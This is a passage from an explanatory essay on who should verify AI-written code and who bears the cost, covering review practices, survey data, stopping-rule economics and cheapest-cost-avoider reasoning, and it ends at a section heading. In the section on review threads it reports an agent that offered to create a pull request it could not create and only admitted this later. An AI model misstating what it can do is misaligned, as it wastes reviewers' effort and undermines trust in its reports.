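# Who should check AI-written code, and who bears the cost of checking it

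## How AI-written code is checked, and by whom

Code verification, or checking, is any work by people or machines to find out whether code does what it should, such as reading it, testing it, proving things about it or watching it run. Software teams have always done some of this. Until recently, the person who submitted code had usually typed it, and so had read it at least once. That is no longer a safe assumption with coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase (the full set of source files behind a product), edit files, run commands and propose finished changes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer can describe what she wants in plain English and, minutes later, have several hundred lines of plausible code that nobody has read. Someone then has to check the code or accept any errors it contains.

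### How much code AI writes

The highest figures come from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* credits Claude, the company's model, with more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude made more than 90% of contributions in September, citing the company's filing for a stock-market listing. The apparent rise may be due to a difference in counting. The May figure covers lines that reached production, and Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more with scripts and experiments included. The filing doesn't define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and Anthropic acknowledges there that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

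Google's number is also self-reported. In *Cloud Next '26*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the share of new code that was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. For code outside the big AI companies, Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* which estimated in January that AI wrote about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That estimate is probably out of date, because by Anthropic's count the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

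None of these figures measures checking. Google's phrase "approved by engineers" comes closest, but an engineer can approve code after an hour of study or with a single click.

### One change, from prompt to product

In a hypothetical example, a developer works for a company that sells concert tickets. Her manager wants buyers to be able to return a ticket for a refund up to 48 hours before the show, and she types that into a coding agent in roughly those words.

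The agent searches the codebase for the parts that handle orders and payments, writes the new code, and then writes tests. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the product on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected answer. Here, a request made 50 hours before the show should be approved, and one made 40 hours before should be refused. The agent runs the tests and fixes whatever fails until they all pass. It has access to the source files, the request and the output of its own commands, but not to anything the company never wrote down.

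Suppose the agent makes a mistake. The company's database stores each show's starting time as the local time at the venue, with no time zone, while its servers run on Universal Time. The new code compares the two as though they were in the same time zone. For an eight o'clock show in Los Angeles in summer, this moves the refund deadline seven hours too early, so a buyer who asks 50 hours ahead is refused. The agent's tests still pass because they rest on the same assumption. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests produced in one model's context can share errors, so the mere existence of AI-written tests is not evidence that the code is correct.

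The submitter, who had the AI write the code and puts it forward under her own name, checks it next. She can read the diff, which shows every line the change adds or removes, and try the feature herself. She also knows better than anyone who checks it later what she asked for and why. But she is likely to miss the time-zone error, which is in an ordinary-looking line that compares two times.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 63% compared an agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff. Only 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how much checking takes place. Even so, 69% agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with what agents produce. Some developers no longer try to read every line. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes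 code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, quotes the programmer Peter Steinberger as saying, "I don't read much code anymore." Osmani thinks the submitter should give the reviewer a sentence or two on the purpose of the change, proof that it works (logs, screenshots, passing tests), a note on how risky it is and which parts AI wrote, and one or two places where a human opinion would help.

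When the developer is satisfied, she opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase submitted for review before anyone merges it. Merging adds the change to the shared version of the code from which the company builds its product.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI). A server rebuilds the product with the change included and runs all the team's accumulated tests. It often also runs static analysis (software that scans code for known bad patterns without executing it) and searches for security holes and leaked passwords. CI covers far more of the product than any one person has in mind, and it would show at once if the refund code had broken the seating plan. But it can only find faults that somebody has already written a test or rule for. The ticket company has never offered refunds, so its existing tests don't cover refund deadlines in other time zones.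 Automated checks are an old and inexpensive precaution, but not every team uses them. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports on a survey by TestMu AI, a vendor of testing tools, in which only 41% of teams ran automated checks on AI-written code before merging it.

After CI there may be an automated review, in which an AI system instead of a person comments on the change or approves it. The AI reviewer has the diff and usually the surrounding code, but its only information about the change's purpose is the description the submitter or her agent wrote. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. After running this reviewer on past changes, the company concluded that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That would be useful if the result holds up, because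 nobody had caught those bugs before they caused incidents. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product on its own past changes, and it doesn't report how many false alarms its engineers would have had to check.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, sponsored the survey. Whether such a reviewer would catch the time zones depends largely on how differently it works from the agent that missed them.

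In most teams the AI reviewer only comments. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, proposes giving it a signed identity, entries in the audit log and the same power to approve or block a merge that a human reviewer has. Meta has already moved partway toward this. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes Meta's RADAR system, which automates review for selected changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones, presumably including code that pays out money, to people. Of more than 535,000 changes that RADAR had reviewed, over 331,000 went into the codebase, and Meta's engineers later reversed them about a third as often as other changes. One would expect a gap like that even if RADAR's review added nothing, because the system selects safer changes to begin with.

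A human reviewer, someone other than the submitter, examines the change before it is merged. In an open-source project, a maintainer decides whether to accept the change and looks after the code afterwards. A reviewer has the diff, the description, the test results and any AI comments, and often knows things about the system that the submitter doesn't. For example, a reviewer who spent a week on a time-zone bug last year might spot another in seconds.

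Reviewers usually don't know what the prompt was, what the agent tried first, or how much of the result the submitter understood. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note that reviewers rarely know how each line came about and have to guess from cues such as the description, the commit history and the submitter's replies. They distinguish correctness from reviewability, the extent to which a change comes with the context, evidence and accountable person a reviewer needs, so a correct change can still be very hard to review. The refund change could come with a polished description and a full set of passing tests, and the reviewer still wouldn't know whether anyone had considered Los Angeles.

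The evidence on how often people review AI-written code seems to conflict. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that the people who did take part were often steering the agent rather than examining its code independently. In the LeadDev survey, as reported by Inc. Russia, 82% of respondents said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said they grasp only the general intent of the code, and another 11% mainly check that it runs and passes its tests. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a review. Each reviewer also faces more and larger changes than before.

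Someone with permission then merges the change, and the company releases it. After that, engineers watch error rates, crash reports and complaints, and they can reverse the change. Unlike every earlier check, monitoring covers real buyers and real shows, which is a great advantage. But it is poor at catching the refund bug, because nothing crashes. The software refuses the refund and the logs look normal, so the first person to detect the error is a customer in Los Angeles who counts the 48 hours.

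Pichai has started to cite evidence from this stage. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that he now considers the AI share of code a poor measure, and instead cites a 30% rise in submitted changes and a one-third fall in rollbacks during the four weeks after Google introduced its coding agent Argon. Rollbacks are a better measure than AI share, but the count includes only errors that somebody noticed and traced to their source, and four weeks is a short time for a subtle bug to surface. Many companies collect less data than this. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their firms track defects found after release, while 30% said their firms track their use of AI tokens, the units in which providers bill for model use.

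### Four meanings of "it works"

When a developer says that code works, she may mean any of several things, and different people are in a position to confirm them.

Before anyone read the refund code, the agent had established that it runs without crashing and returns an answer. But the code does not meet its specification, the statement of what it should do, because it does not measure "48 hours before the show" by the clock at the venue. To discover this, somebody has to compare the code with the specification. A test can also reveal the error, but only if whoever wrote the test read the specification more carefully than whoever wrote the code.

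Even if the reviewer catches the error and the developer fixes it, a buyer could still sell his ticket to a stranger and claim the refund as well. The stranger would learn only at the door that the ticket had been refunded. This can happen because the company lets buyers transfer tickets, which the manager's request didn't mention. The code meets the specification but doesn't do what the company wanted. Comparing output with requirements, as 63% of the developers in the survey do, won't expose this fault, because the fault is in the requirements. Finding it takes someone who knows about transfers and considers how buyers might abuse them.

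Accepting responsibility for a change means agreeing to explain it, repair it and answer for it when it goes wrong (the legal consequences are a separate matter). A person can do this without having checked anything. In the TestMu AI survey, 81% admitted to merging AI-generated code that they did not fully understand. An AI reviewer, on the other hand, may check a change thoroughly but be unable to answer for it, which is why Osmani insists that a human must take responsibility however much of the work AI has done.

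### Who is involved

The submitter and the reviewer do most of the visible work, but inside a firm the employer decides how many hours go to review, which automated checks exist and whether anyone gets credit for careful reading. The employer also loses customers if things go badly. Only 14% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. An open-source project often has no employer, and its maintainers review code in their own time.

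The tool provider, which supplies the model or the coding agent, can test its agent on thousands of tasks and learn that the agent mishandles time zones in general, which no single customer could easily establish. But the provider doesn't know that this particular customer allows ticket transfers.

The last group is the users, who see only the finished product, had no part in the decisions, and bear many of the failures. In the example, the buyer in Los Angeles loses the price of a ticket. The developer might have prevented the error with one more sentence in her prompt, the reviewer with ten more minutes, the employer with a shared set of time-zone tests, and the tool provider with an agent that asks about time zones before it writes date arithmetic. Each precaution would take time or money from a different party. The question is who should do which check, and who should pay for the checking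 and for the errors it misses.

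## What checking costs, and how much of it is worth paying for

An hour spent checking the refund code can't be spent on anything else. Before deciding who should do the checking, it helps to know what an hour of it achieves and when a sensible company would stop paying for more.

Verification cost is the time, money and expertise spent on checking a change. Residual loss is the expected harm from errors that get through. People often add the two together. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes a "verification tax" that covers test servers, reviewers' time, security analysis, rework and failures that escape into the product. That sum is useful for working out a company's total bill, but less useful for deciding how much to check, because the company spends more on checking in order to reduce its residual loss.

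### Where the time goes

Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on the refund change. She spends the first 25 minutes finding out what the manager asked for, how orders and payments fit together, and what else in the product depends on them. A developer who writes code by hand learns much of this along the way and can pass it on. If an agent wrote the code while the developer did something else, there may be nobody to ask. Clifford, who co-founded a company that sells AI tools, argues in the post *Agentics* that developers who never build a mental model of the code have skipped their first check of its logic. They also don't know which parts most need a second look.

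She then reads the diff for 15 minutes. A reviewer can no longer safely skim the tidy parts. Careless work often used to look careless, but Fahn and Li, in an essay on AI inside organisations, point out that AI now easily produces length, polish and coherence, which were once rough signals of effort.

She spends the last 20 minutes running the code, setting up invented shows in a few cities and asking for refunds at different times. The computing costs little compared with paying someone who knows what to try. A reviewer who only thinks of shows in London could run the code all afternoon without finding the time-zone error.

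The reviewer's hour doesn't include the delay or any rework. The change may wait a day before she gets to it, and during that time the company can't sell tickets with the new refund terms. The developer moves on to other work, so when the comments arrive she has to remind herself how the change works. If the reviewer found a problem, the developer also has to fix it and run the tests again before a second review.

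This work can easily take more time than the reviewer spends. Bhati cites a figure from Google that a developer spends about 60 minutes actively working on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it. He also cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, in which users committed only 44% of the code the agents produced. Much of the rest was presumably rework, although an agent can discard its own draft without taking up anyone's time.

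### When to stop

Under a standard rule in economics, checking is worth paying for until the next unit of effort costs more than the loss it prevents.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the refund code contains a serious error, and that the error would cost $2,000 in wrongly refused refunds, complaints and repairs. The expected loss without checking is $400. An hour of review costs $100 and catches 60% of errors, so it reduces the expected loss by $240 and is worth buying. That leaves an 8% chance of an error. A second hour is less productive because the reviewer has already found the easy errors. If it catches half of what remains, it saves $80 and costs $100, so the company should stop after one hour.

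| Hours of checking | Chance that an error remains | Verification cost | Residual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| 1 | 8% | $100 | $160 | $260 |
| 2 | 4% | $200 | $80 | $280 |

So the company rationally releases code that has an 8% chance of being wrong. If a buyer later finds a bug, that alone doesn't prove that anyone checked too little.

How much checking is worth paying for depends heavily on how much an error would cost. If it would cost less than about $830, even the first hour of checking costs more than it saves. If it would cost $20,000, and each further hour catches half of the remaining errors, the second, third and fourth hours save $800, $400 and $200, and the fifth only breaks even. So a team that gives every change the same review is almost certainly spending too much on some changes and too little on others.

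The cost of checking also includes waiting and rework. The first hour of review finds an error 12% of the time, so if fixing an error before release costs $300, rework adds an expected $36 to the reviewer's $100 wage. If the day's wait also costs $50 in sales, the expected total is $186. The hour is still worth paying for, but by a much smaller margin than the wage alone would suggest.

The rule can mislead when a review takes some time before it catches anything. Our reviewer's first 25 minutes cost about $42 and catch nothing, so if she judged each minute separately, she would never start. She has to compare the cost of the whole hour with what it saves. For the same reason, it is often cheaper to give her the next change to the refund code too, while she still remembers how the code works.

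A company rarely knows any of these numbers. It could estimate the chance of an error from its own history, but the LeadDev survey suggests that most firms don't keep the necessary records, so they are presumably guessing.

Cheap code also makes an extra hour of review more valuable when reviewers are short of time. Suppose the team's reviewers have 20 hours a week, and coding agents raise the number of changes like this one from 20 a week to 60. All 60 are worth a first hour of review, but the reviewers can only cover 20. Unless the company can find another 40 hours from people who know the codebase, it must leave 40 changes waiting or merge them unchecked. Merging them unchecked adds $240 of expected loss per change, or $9,600 a week. One more hour of review would then be worth $240 to the company but cost only $100. This is roughly what people mean when they say that checking has become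 the bottleneck.

### A model of cheap work and expensive checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this idea to the whole economy. It orders all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest, and gives each task two costs.

The cost to automate task *i* is *i* / *K*, where *K* stands for computing power combined with reusable knowledge. As *K* grows, every task gets cheaper for AI to do. The cost to verify the result is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the wage, *S* is the checker's stock of experience and *t* is the feedback delay, the time it takes to find out whether the result is good. That delay is milliseconds for a mistake that stops code from compiling and years for a venture-capital investment. More experience or faster feedback can lower the cost to verify, but computing power doesn't appear in the formula.

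A firm hands a task to AI if doing so costs less than the wage. It can afford to have a person check the result if the check costs less than the firm's verification budget, *B*, which is the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
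| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap is the fraction of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the fraction that people can check affordably. Suppose that, of ten equally important tasks, AI can do six cheaply, people can afford to check five, and three are in both groups. The verifiable share is 30% and the gap is 10 percentage points. The other three tasks that AI can do cheaply are too expensive to check, so the risk zone covers 30% of the work, three times the gap. Catalini and colleagues recognise this, and say that the danger comes from the risk zone itself. The gap can even be negative while the risk zone still contains tasks.

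The refund code is cheap to automate, but feedback may take weeks to arrive, when a buyer complains. Depending on the budget, it could fall in either of the top two zones. In this model, the delay raises the cost to verify because the checker is answerable for the result until it is known whether the code was right. By the definitions above, part of that cost is residual loss, so some work that is "too expensive to check" in the model may be quick to check but risky to vouch for.

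Having an expert check the code isn't always cheaper. An engineer who checks twice as fast but costs three times as much per hour makes each check cost 50% more. Catalini and colleagues suggest that this could push difficult work into the risk zone as good checkers become scarcer.

In their model, Catalini and colleagues assume the wage, the verification budget, the growth of computing power and the two cost formulas. From these they derive that the share of tasks AI can do affordably approaches 100% as computing power grows, and that the verifiable share can never exceed the share that people can afford to check. They also derive that larger budgets, faster feedback and more experience all tend to raise the verifiable share. By further assuming that automation displaces the routine work on which juniors learn, they derive that experience declines.

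The mathematics is sound, but the central result nearly restates the assumptions. In the model, more computing power lowers the cost of having AI do the work but doesn't affect the cost of having people check it, so if computing power grows for long enough, AI will be able to do more than people can check. Catalini and colleagues also sketch a version in which AI does the checking, and argue that shared blind spots would make that checking unreliable. They don't estimate either version from data.

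They also assume that checking limits output. Their equation for productive work multiplies the labour of AI agents by the verifiable share, so unchecked work contributes nothing. In the ticket example, though, unchecked code is right four times out of five, so a company that merged it would get a lot of working software along with some expensive mistakes. The model also treats each task as either affordable to check or not, which excludes a company that pays for one hour of checking, declines the second and accepts the remaining 8%. The model is a good way to organise the problem, but we can't use it to estimate how much checking holds back software today.

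### Does checking limit output?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best data so far in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's internal records to find out when each one started using AI tools. They matched adopters with similarly active developers from the same week one year earlier and compared how the two groups' output changed.

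Their main finding is that using all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that go out to users, by 30%.

However, the first and last of those figures don't cover the same tools. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so Demirer and colleagues report no release effect for them. The 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, while the 30% comes from autocomplete and interactive agents alone. It is fairer to follow one kind of tool through every stage. These are the increases they found 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

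| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% |
| Files changed | 50.8% | 187.0% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% |

The gains still shrink a great deal, so the general finding holds. But much of the shrinkage happens between lines of code and commits, before a reviewer would normally see anything. Padding may explain some of it, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. Review would matter most between pull requests and releases, but that is also when teams combine changes and decide what to publish and when. A release can also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases wouldn't show. The estimated increase in releases was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for the interactive agents from GitHub and OpenAI,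 although the GitHub and OpenAI estimates are imprecise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, mostly human. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. A value this low means that extra code is of little use without extra human effort. If their estimates are right, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%, with all else unchanged.

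Demirer and colleagues base that estimate on autocomplete alone and describe it as suggestive. Interactive agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, far above the 59% ceiling. They take this as a sign that the newer tools help with the later stages too, so the ceiling can move. Like Catalini and colleagues, they assume that AI output is worthless until a person reviews it, unless AI has taken over that stage completely. They don't measure checking separately from the other work people do.

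Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Downloads of new apps in the Google and Chrome stores didn't rise either. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went up from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have only so much attention to give to new apps, and the researchers can't tell which. If limited attention is the reason, more checking wouldn't increase use, even if it removed every bug.

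For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation is a thread of comments attached to a particular block of changed code. Threads averaged 1.76 rounds of comments when people reviewed human-written code, and were 11.8% longer, or about two rounds, when people reviewed agent-written code.

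One of the longer threads shows where the extra rounds can come from. A reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, and only later explained that it couldn't. The thread ran to 16 turns, and the reviewer ended by wishing the agent had mentioned this before offering.

An 11.8% increase is modest, and it is an increase in comments, not in hours spent reviewing. A reviewer might study a change for an hour and leave one comment. Only 6,519 of the conversations involve a person reviewing agent-written code. Zhong and colleagues also classify code by the account that submitted it, so they count agent-written code as human-written when a developer submits it under her own name, as in the ticket example. The true difference could be larger or smaller than the one they report.

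The difference was larger in how often comments led to changes. A related change followed, without any further exchange with an AI, in 47.6% of the threads on human-written code and 17.5% of those on agent-written code. Reviewers' effort may be wasted more often on agents' pull requests, but these figures aren't enough to establish that, because Zhong and colleagues count a thread as producing no change if the project rejected the whole pull request, and rejecting bad code is a good result of a review.

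They also found that automated review gives developers more to read. AI reviewers made 88,011 specific code suggestions, mostly on human-written changes, and developers adopted 16.6% of them, compared with 56.5% of people's suggestions. Dismissing an ignored AI suggestion may have taken only a few seconds, but there were more than 70,000 of them.

Checking probably holds back some software, mainly because there is so much more code to check, not because each change takes much longer. Neither dataset can show how large the effect is. To measure it, someone would have to record the hours spent checking, or give some teams more reviewing time and compare what they release.

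### AI can make checking cheaper too

One objection is that AI also writes tests, explains unfamiliar code and builds tools for finding bugs. If it cuts the work of checking code as fast as it cuts the work of writing it, there is no reason for a bottleneck to last.

Clifford, who worries a lot about unchecked code, had an agent set up nightly fuzzing while he was building a tool for command-line programs. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see what breaks. Setting this up took about two extra hours, and he says he could never have justified such thorough testing without the agent. This is one developer's account, and his company sells AI tools, but the saving is plausible.

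Savings like this can change the result of the stopping rule. Suppose $20 worth of AI-written tests catch 70% of the errors in the refund code, cutting the chance of an error from 20% to 6%. An hour of human review that catches 60% of the remaining errors would then save only $72, so the company should skip it. It would spend $80 less on checking than before and release fewer errors. The same tests can also check the next ten changes to the refund code, whereas a reviewer has to read each new change.

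But if the tests share the agent's mistaken assumption about time zones, they might catch only 20% of errors. The chance of an error would then still be 16%, and the hour of human review would save $192, so it would be worth paying for even if all the tests had passed.

AI-written tests can be valuable, but counting them is a poor way to judge how well anyone has checked the code. Bhati describes a system at Meta that generated tests and then filtered them. In one evaluation on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended after filtering. Bhati also cites a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved. Many of those tests displayed what the code did without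 comparing it with a right answer, and telling the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the results.

Explanations have a similar limitation. An agent can summarise in seconds how orders and payments are related, which might save the reviewer most of her 25 minutes. But if the agent misunderstood the starting times when it wrote the code, it will probably misdescribe them just as fluently. She has to check the explanation against something else, although that may still be quicker than working without one.

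Catalini and colleagues deal with the objection partly by definition. Once someone can reduce a check to a measurement, such as whether the code passes a test, they reclassify it from verification to execution, the kind of work that AI makes cheap. By this definition, verification always stays expensive. That is no reason for a company to be pessimistic, since it saves money when a check becomes cheap, whatever an economist calls the work.

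How far the objection goes depends on whether anyone can state the right answer. Fahn and Li point out that software can check a formal mathematical proof precisely, but they think much of software design still depends on judgement. They advise shifting effort earlier, into specifications and tests. For the refund code, someone could specify that two buyers who ask 50 hours before their shows must get the same answer wherever the venues are. An agent could then try thousands of combinations of cities and dates and would find the time-zone error almost at once. It wouldn't find the ticket-transfer loophole unless someone had thought to add a rule against it.

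## Which party can find an error at the lowest cost

The reviewer needed 25 minutes to learn what the refund change was for, while the developer who typed the prompt already knew. An hour of checking costs the company about the same whoever does it, but what it achieves depends on who does it. Scholars of law and economics have a rule that the job of preventing a harm should go to whoever can do it most cheaply.

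### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, apply the rule to accidents and pollution. They want to minimise the sum of what accidents cost and what people spend on avoiding them. For code, that sum is residual loss plus verification cost, which the ticket company minimised by stopping after one hour. They would put the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm. This party is usually called the cheapest cost avoider, and Calabresi and Hirschoff relied on the idea when they argued for strict liability.

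A company can apply the idea outside court by assigning each check to the person who can do it at the lowest cost. Who should pay for an error that nobody caught is a separate question.

Often nobody knows which party can find an error at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost on whoever can most easily get that party to act. For the refund code, this is probably the employer, which can ask the developer for another test, choose a reviewer who knows about time zones, or complain to the tool provider. A buyer in Los Angeles can't do any of these. Calabresi and Melamed also treat efficiency as only one reason for giving someone a burden, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice, so a volunteer who could find the error at the lowest cost could still have a good case for refusing.

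Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, asks who should inspect goods that vary in quality. Suppose a shop sells oranges at one price, though some contain more juice than others. A shopper who wants only the best quarter has to inspect about four oranges for each one she buys, and the next shopper inspects her rejects again. If the seller sorts the oranges finely enough that shoppers gain nothing by picking through them, the seller measures each orange once and nobody has to measure it again. Barzel expects competition to lead sellers to do the sorting, provided they can measure as cheaply as buyers can.

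The same waste occurs with code. If the developer tests refund requests at 50 and 40 hours before a show, and the reviewer unknowingly repeats both tests, the company pays twice for the same information. A note in the pull request with the results would prevent the repetition, but only if the reviewer believed it. Trust matters in Barzel's account too, where shops can sell apples in opaque bags because customers trust the seller to have packed a fair selection.

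Barzel uses this reasoning to explain partly why firms exist. When a half-finished product is hard to judge, each business along a production line would have to monitor the work of all the earlier ones, because its supplier gains by exaggerating. A single firm can monitor each stage once. Barzel adds in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs* that employees gain little from manipulating goods or information about them. That seems optimistic about developers who want their code merged by a deadline.

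Code differs from oranges because a second person who reads the same code may find an error that the first one missed. A repeated check is therefore wasteful only if both people look for the same things in the same way.

Buyers can sometimes find a defect at a lower cost than the seller. Barzel points out that some defects are expensive to find in a factory but obvious in use, so a car maker may do better to offer a warranty and let drivers find them. A software company does something similar when it releases a feature and waits for complaints. This is sensible for a misspelled button. But unless the company compensates the buyer in Los Angeles who finds the refund error, she bears the cost of a defect that a warranty would have covered for the driver.

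### Why no single party is cheapest for everything

The case for dividing the work goes as follows:

1. Errors differ in what someone has to know to recognise them.
2. The submitter, the reviewer, the employer and the tool provider know different things.
3. Acquiring missing knowledge is a large part of what a check costs.
4. So whoever already has the relevant knowledge can usually find an error most cheaply, and this will be a different party for different kinds of error.

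An engineer who wrote half the product might find every kind of error faster than anyone else. But her hours are limited, so the company should save them for the errors that other people would miss. This is the usual argument from comparative advantage, which supports dividing the work even when one person is best at all of it.

Dividing the work also has a cost. Once the reviewer has spent 25 minutes learning what the refund change is for, she can look for security flaws and clumsy design in the same reading. If the company assigned each kind of error to a different specialist, it would have to pay every specialist for those 25 minutes. It is probably best to have a few checkers who each look for several kinds of error.

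The refund change could contain any of five kinds:

- **Wrong intent:** the agent refunds the booking fee too, which the manager meant to keep.
- **Broken behaviour:** the agent compares times from different time zones.
- **Security flaw:** a buyer can claim someone else's refund by changing the order number in the web address.
- **Poor fit with the codebase:** the agent writes its own function for converting show times when the company already has one.
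- **Repeated fault:** the agent makes the same time-zone mistake for thousands of other customers.

| Kind of error | Submitter | Reviewer | Employer | Tool provider | Usually cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | Knows what she asked for and can ask the manager | Has only the description | Can write down general policies | Can make the agent ask, but doesn't know the answer | Submitter |
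| Broken behaviour | Can run the feature and say what should happen | Must first learn what should happen | Can run shared tests on every change for very little | Doesn't know this product's rules | Submitter for new features, employer for existing ones |
| Security flaw | Often lacks the training | Can find it if trained in security | Can buy one scanner for every team | Can steer the agent away from common flaws | Employer for known patterns, trained reviewer for the rest |
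| Poor fit with the codebase | May not know what already exists | Knows the codebase and has to live with the result | Can automate style rules but not judgement | Doesn't know the team's habits or plans | Reviewer |
| Repeated fault | Sees it once | Sees it a few times | Sees a pattern if it keeps records | Can test thousands of tasks and correct the agent once | Tool provider |

These are judgements about typical cases, not measurements. The table leaves out automated review because the information an AI reviewer has depends on who runs it and what they give it. Osmani wants both a security tool and a person to check any code that touches logins, payments, secrets or input from outsiders, with the person working through how an attacker might abuse it. The refund code would qualify because it pays out money.

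### What one error costs each party to find

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose, as before, that changes like the refund code have a 20% chance of containing a serious error, that such an error costs $2,000, and that all these errors are mistakes with dates. Everyone's time costs $100 an hour. The reviewer takes an hour and catches 60% of the errors. The developer already knows what the change is for, so she takes half an hour, but she catches only 50% because she shares some of the agent's assumptions. The tool provider spends $100,000 on testing and correcting how its agent handles dates. This prevents 40% of the errors in 100,000 customer changes and costs $1 per change.

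If each party worked alone on 100 changes containing 20 errors, the results would be:

| Party | Cost | Errors caught or prevented | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | $100 | 8 | $12.50 |
| Submitter who can read code | $5,000 | 10 | $500 |
| Reviewer | $10,000 | 12 | $833 |
| Submitter who can't read code | $5,000 | 2 | $2,500 |

The provider can find an error at by far the lowest cost, but only because its customers make so many changes like this one. If they made just 500, the same work would cost $2,500 per error.

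Even at full scale, the provider misses 12 of the 20 errors. If each later checker catches her usual share of the remaining errors, the developer finds six for $5,000, or $833 each, well below the $2,000 that an error costs. The reviewer would then find 3.6 of the last six for $10,000, or about $2,800 each. The company should pay for the developer's half-hour but not for the reviewer's hour, unless the reviewer is also likely to find other kinds of error.

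Now suppose the submitter works in marketing and can't read code. She can try the feature, but she notices only one date error in ten. Of the 12 errors left after the provider's work, her half-hour checks would find 1.2, at more than $4,000 each. The reviewer would find 7.2, at about $1,400 each. The reviewer now finds errors at a lower cost, so the company should skip the submitter's check for date errors and pay the reviewer.

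The marketing employee can still find the booking fee error at the lowest cost. She can request a refund, see the amount on the screen, and know within two minutes that it is wrong. She cannot read code, which makes her bad at finding some errors but hardly matters for others.

### Should the submitter prove that the change works?

Osmani thinks developers should prove that their code works, because leaving out the proof only moves the work to someone else. He still wants a second person to approve changes made by a team, and to concentrate on what AI tends to miss, such as duplicated code and the company's plans. He also values review because it spreads knowledge. If the submitter can't explain her code, the on-call engineer who has to repair it has nobody to ask.

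In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) proposes that the submitter do even more and the reviewer less. He thinks the developer who opens the pull request is responsible for it, however much of it an agent wrote. She needn't know every line, but she should know what behaviour has changed and what the risks are. She should also have agents look for bugs before anyone else sees the change, since a review agent that runs afterwards causes delay and makes her switch back to a task she had left. Her description should ask for the help she needs, such as a better name for a new interface or a second opinion on a changed default. Bakker would merge the change without further review if the developer has no questions, the team trusts its members, and the automated checks are good enough.

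This avoids the duplicate measurement that Barzel worried about, and it is probably right for many small changes in an experienced team. But it depends on the submitter knowing what to ask. The developer wouldn't have asked about time zones, because it didn't occur to her that they mattered, or about the duplicated time-conversion function, because she didn't know the company already had one. Bakker suggests using tools to identify risky changes, which helps when a tool can detect the risk. To catch code that fits poorly with the existing codebase, a reviewer who knows the codebase could spend five minutes on each change that arrives without questions, at a cost of about $8, much less than a full review.

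### Should experts supervise the agents?

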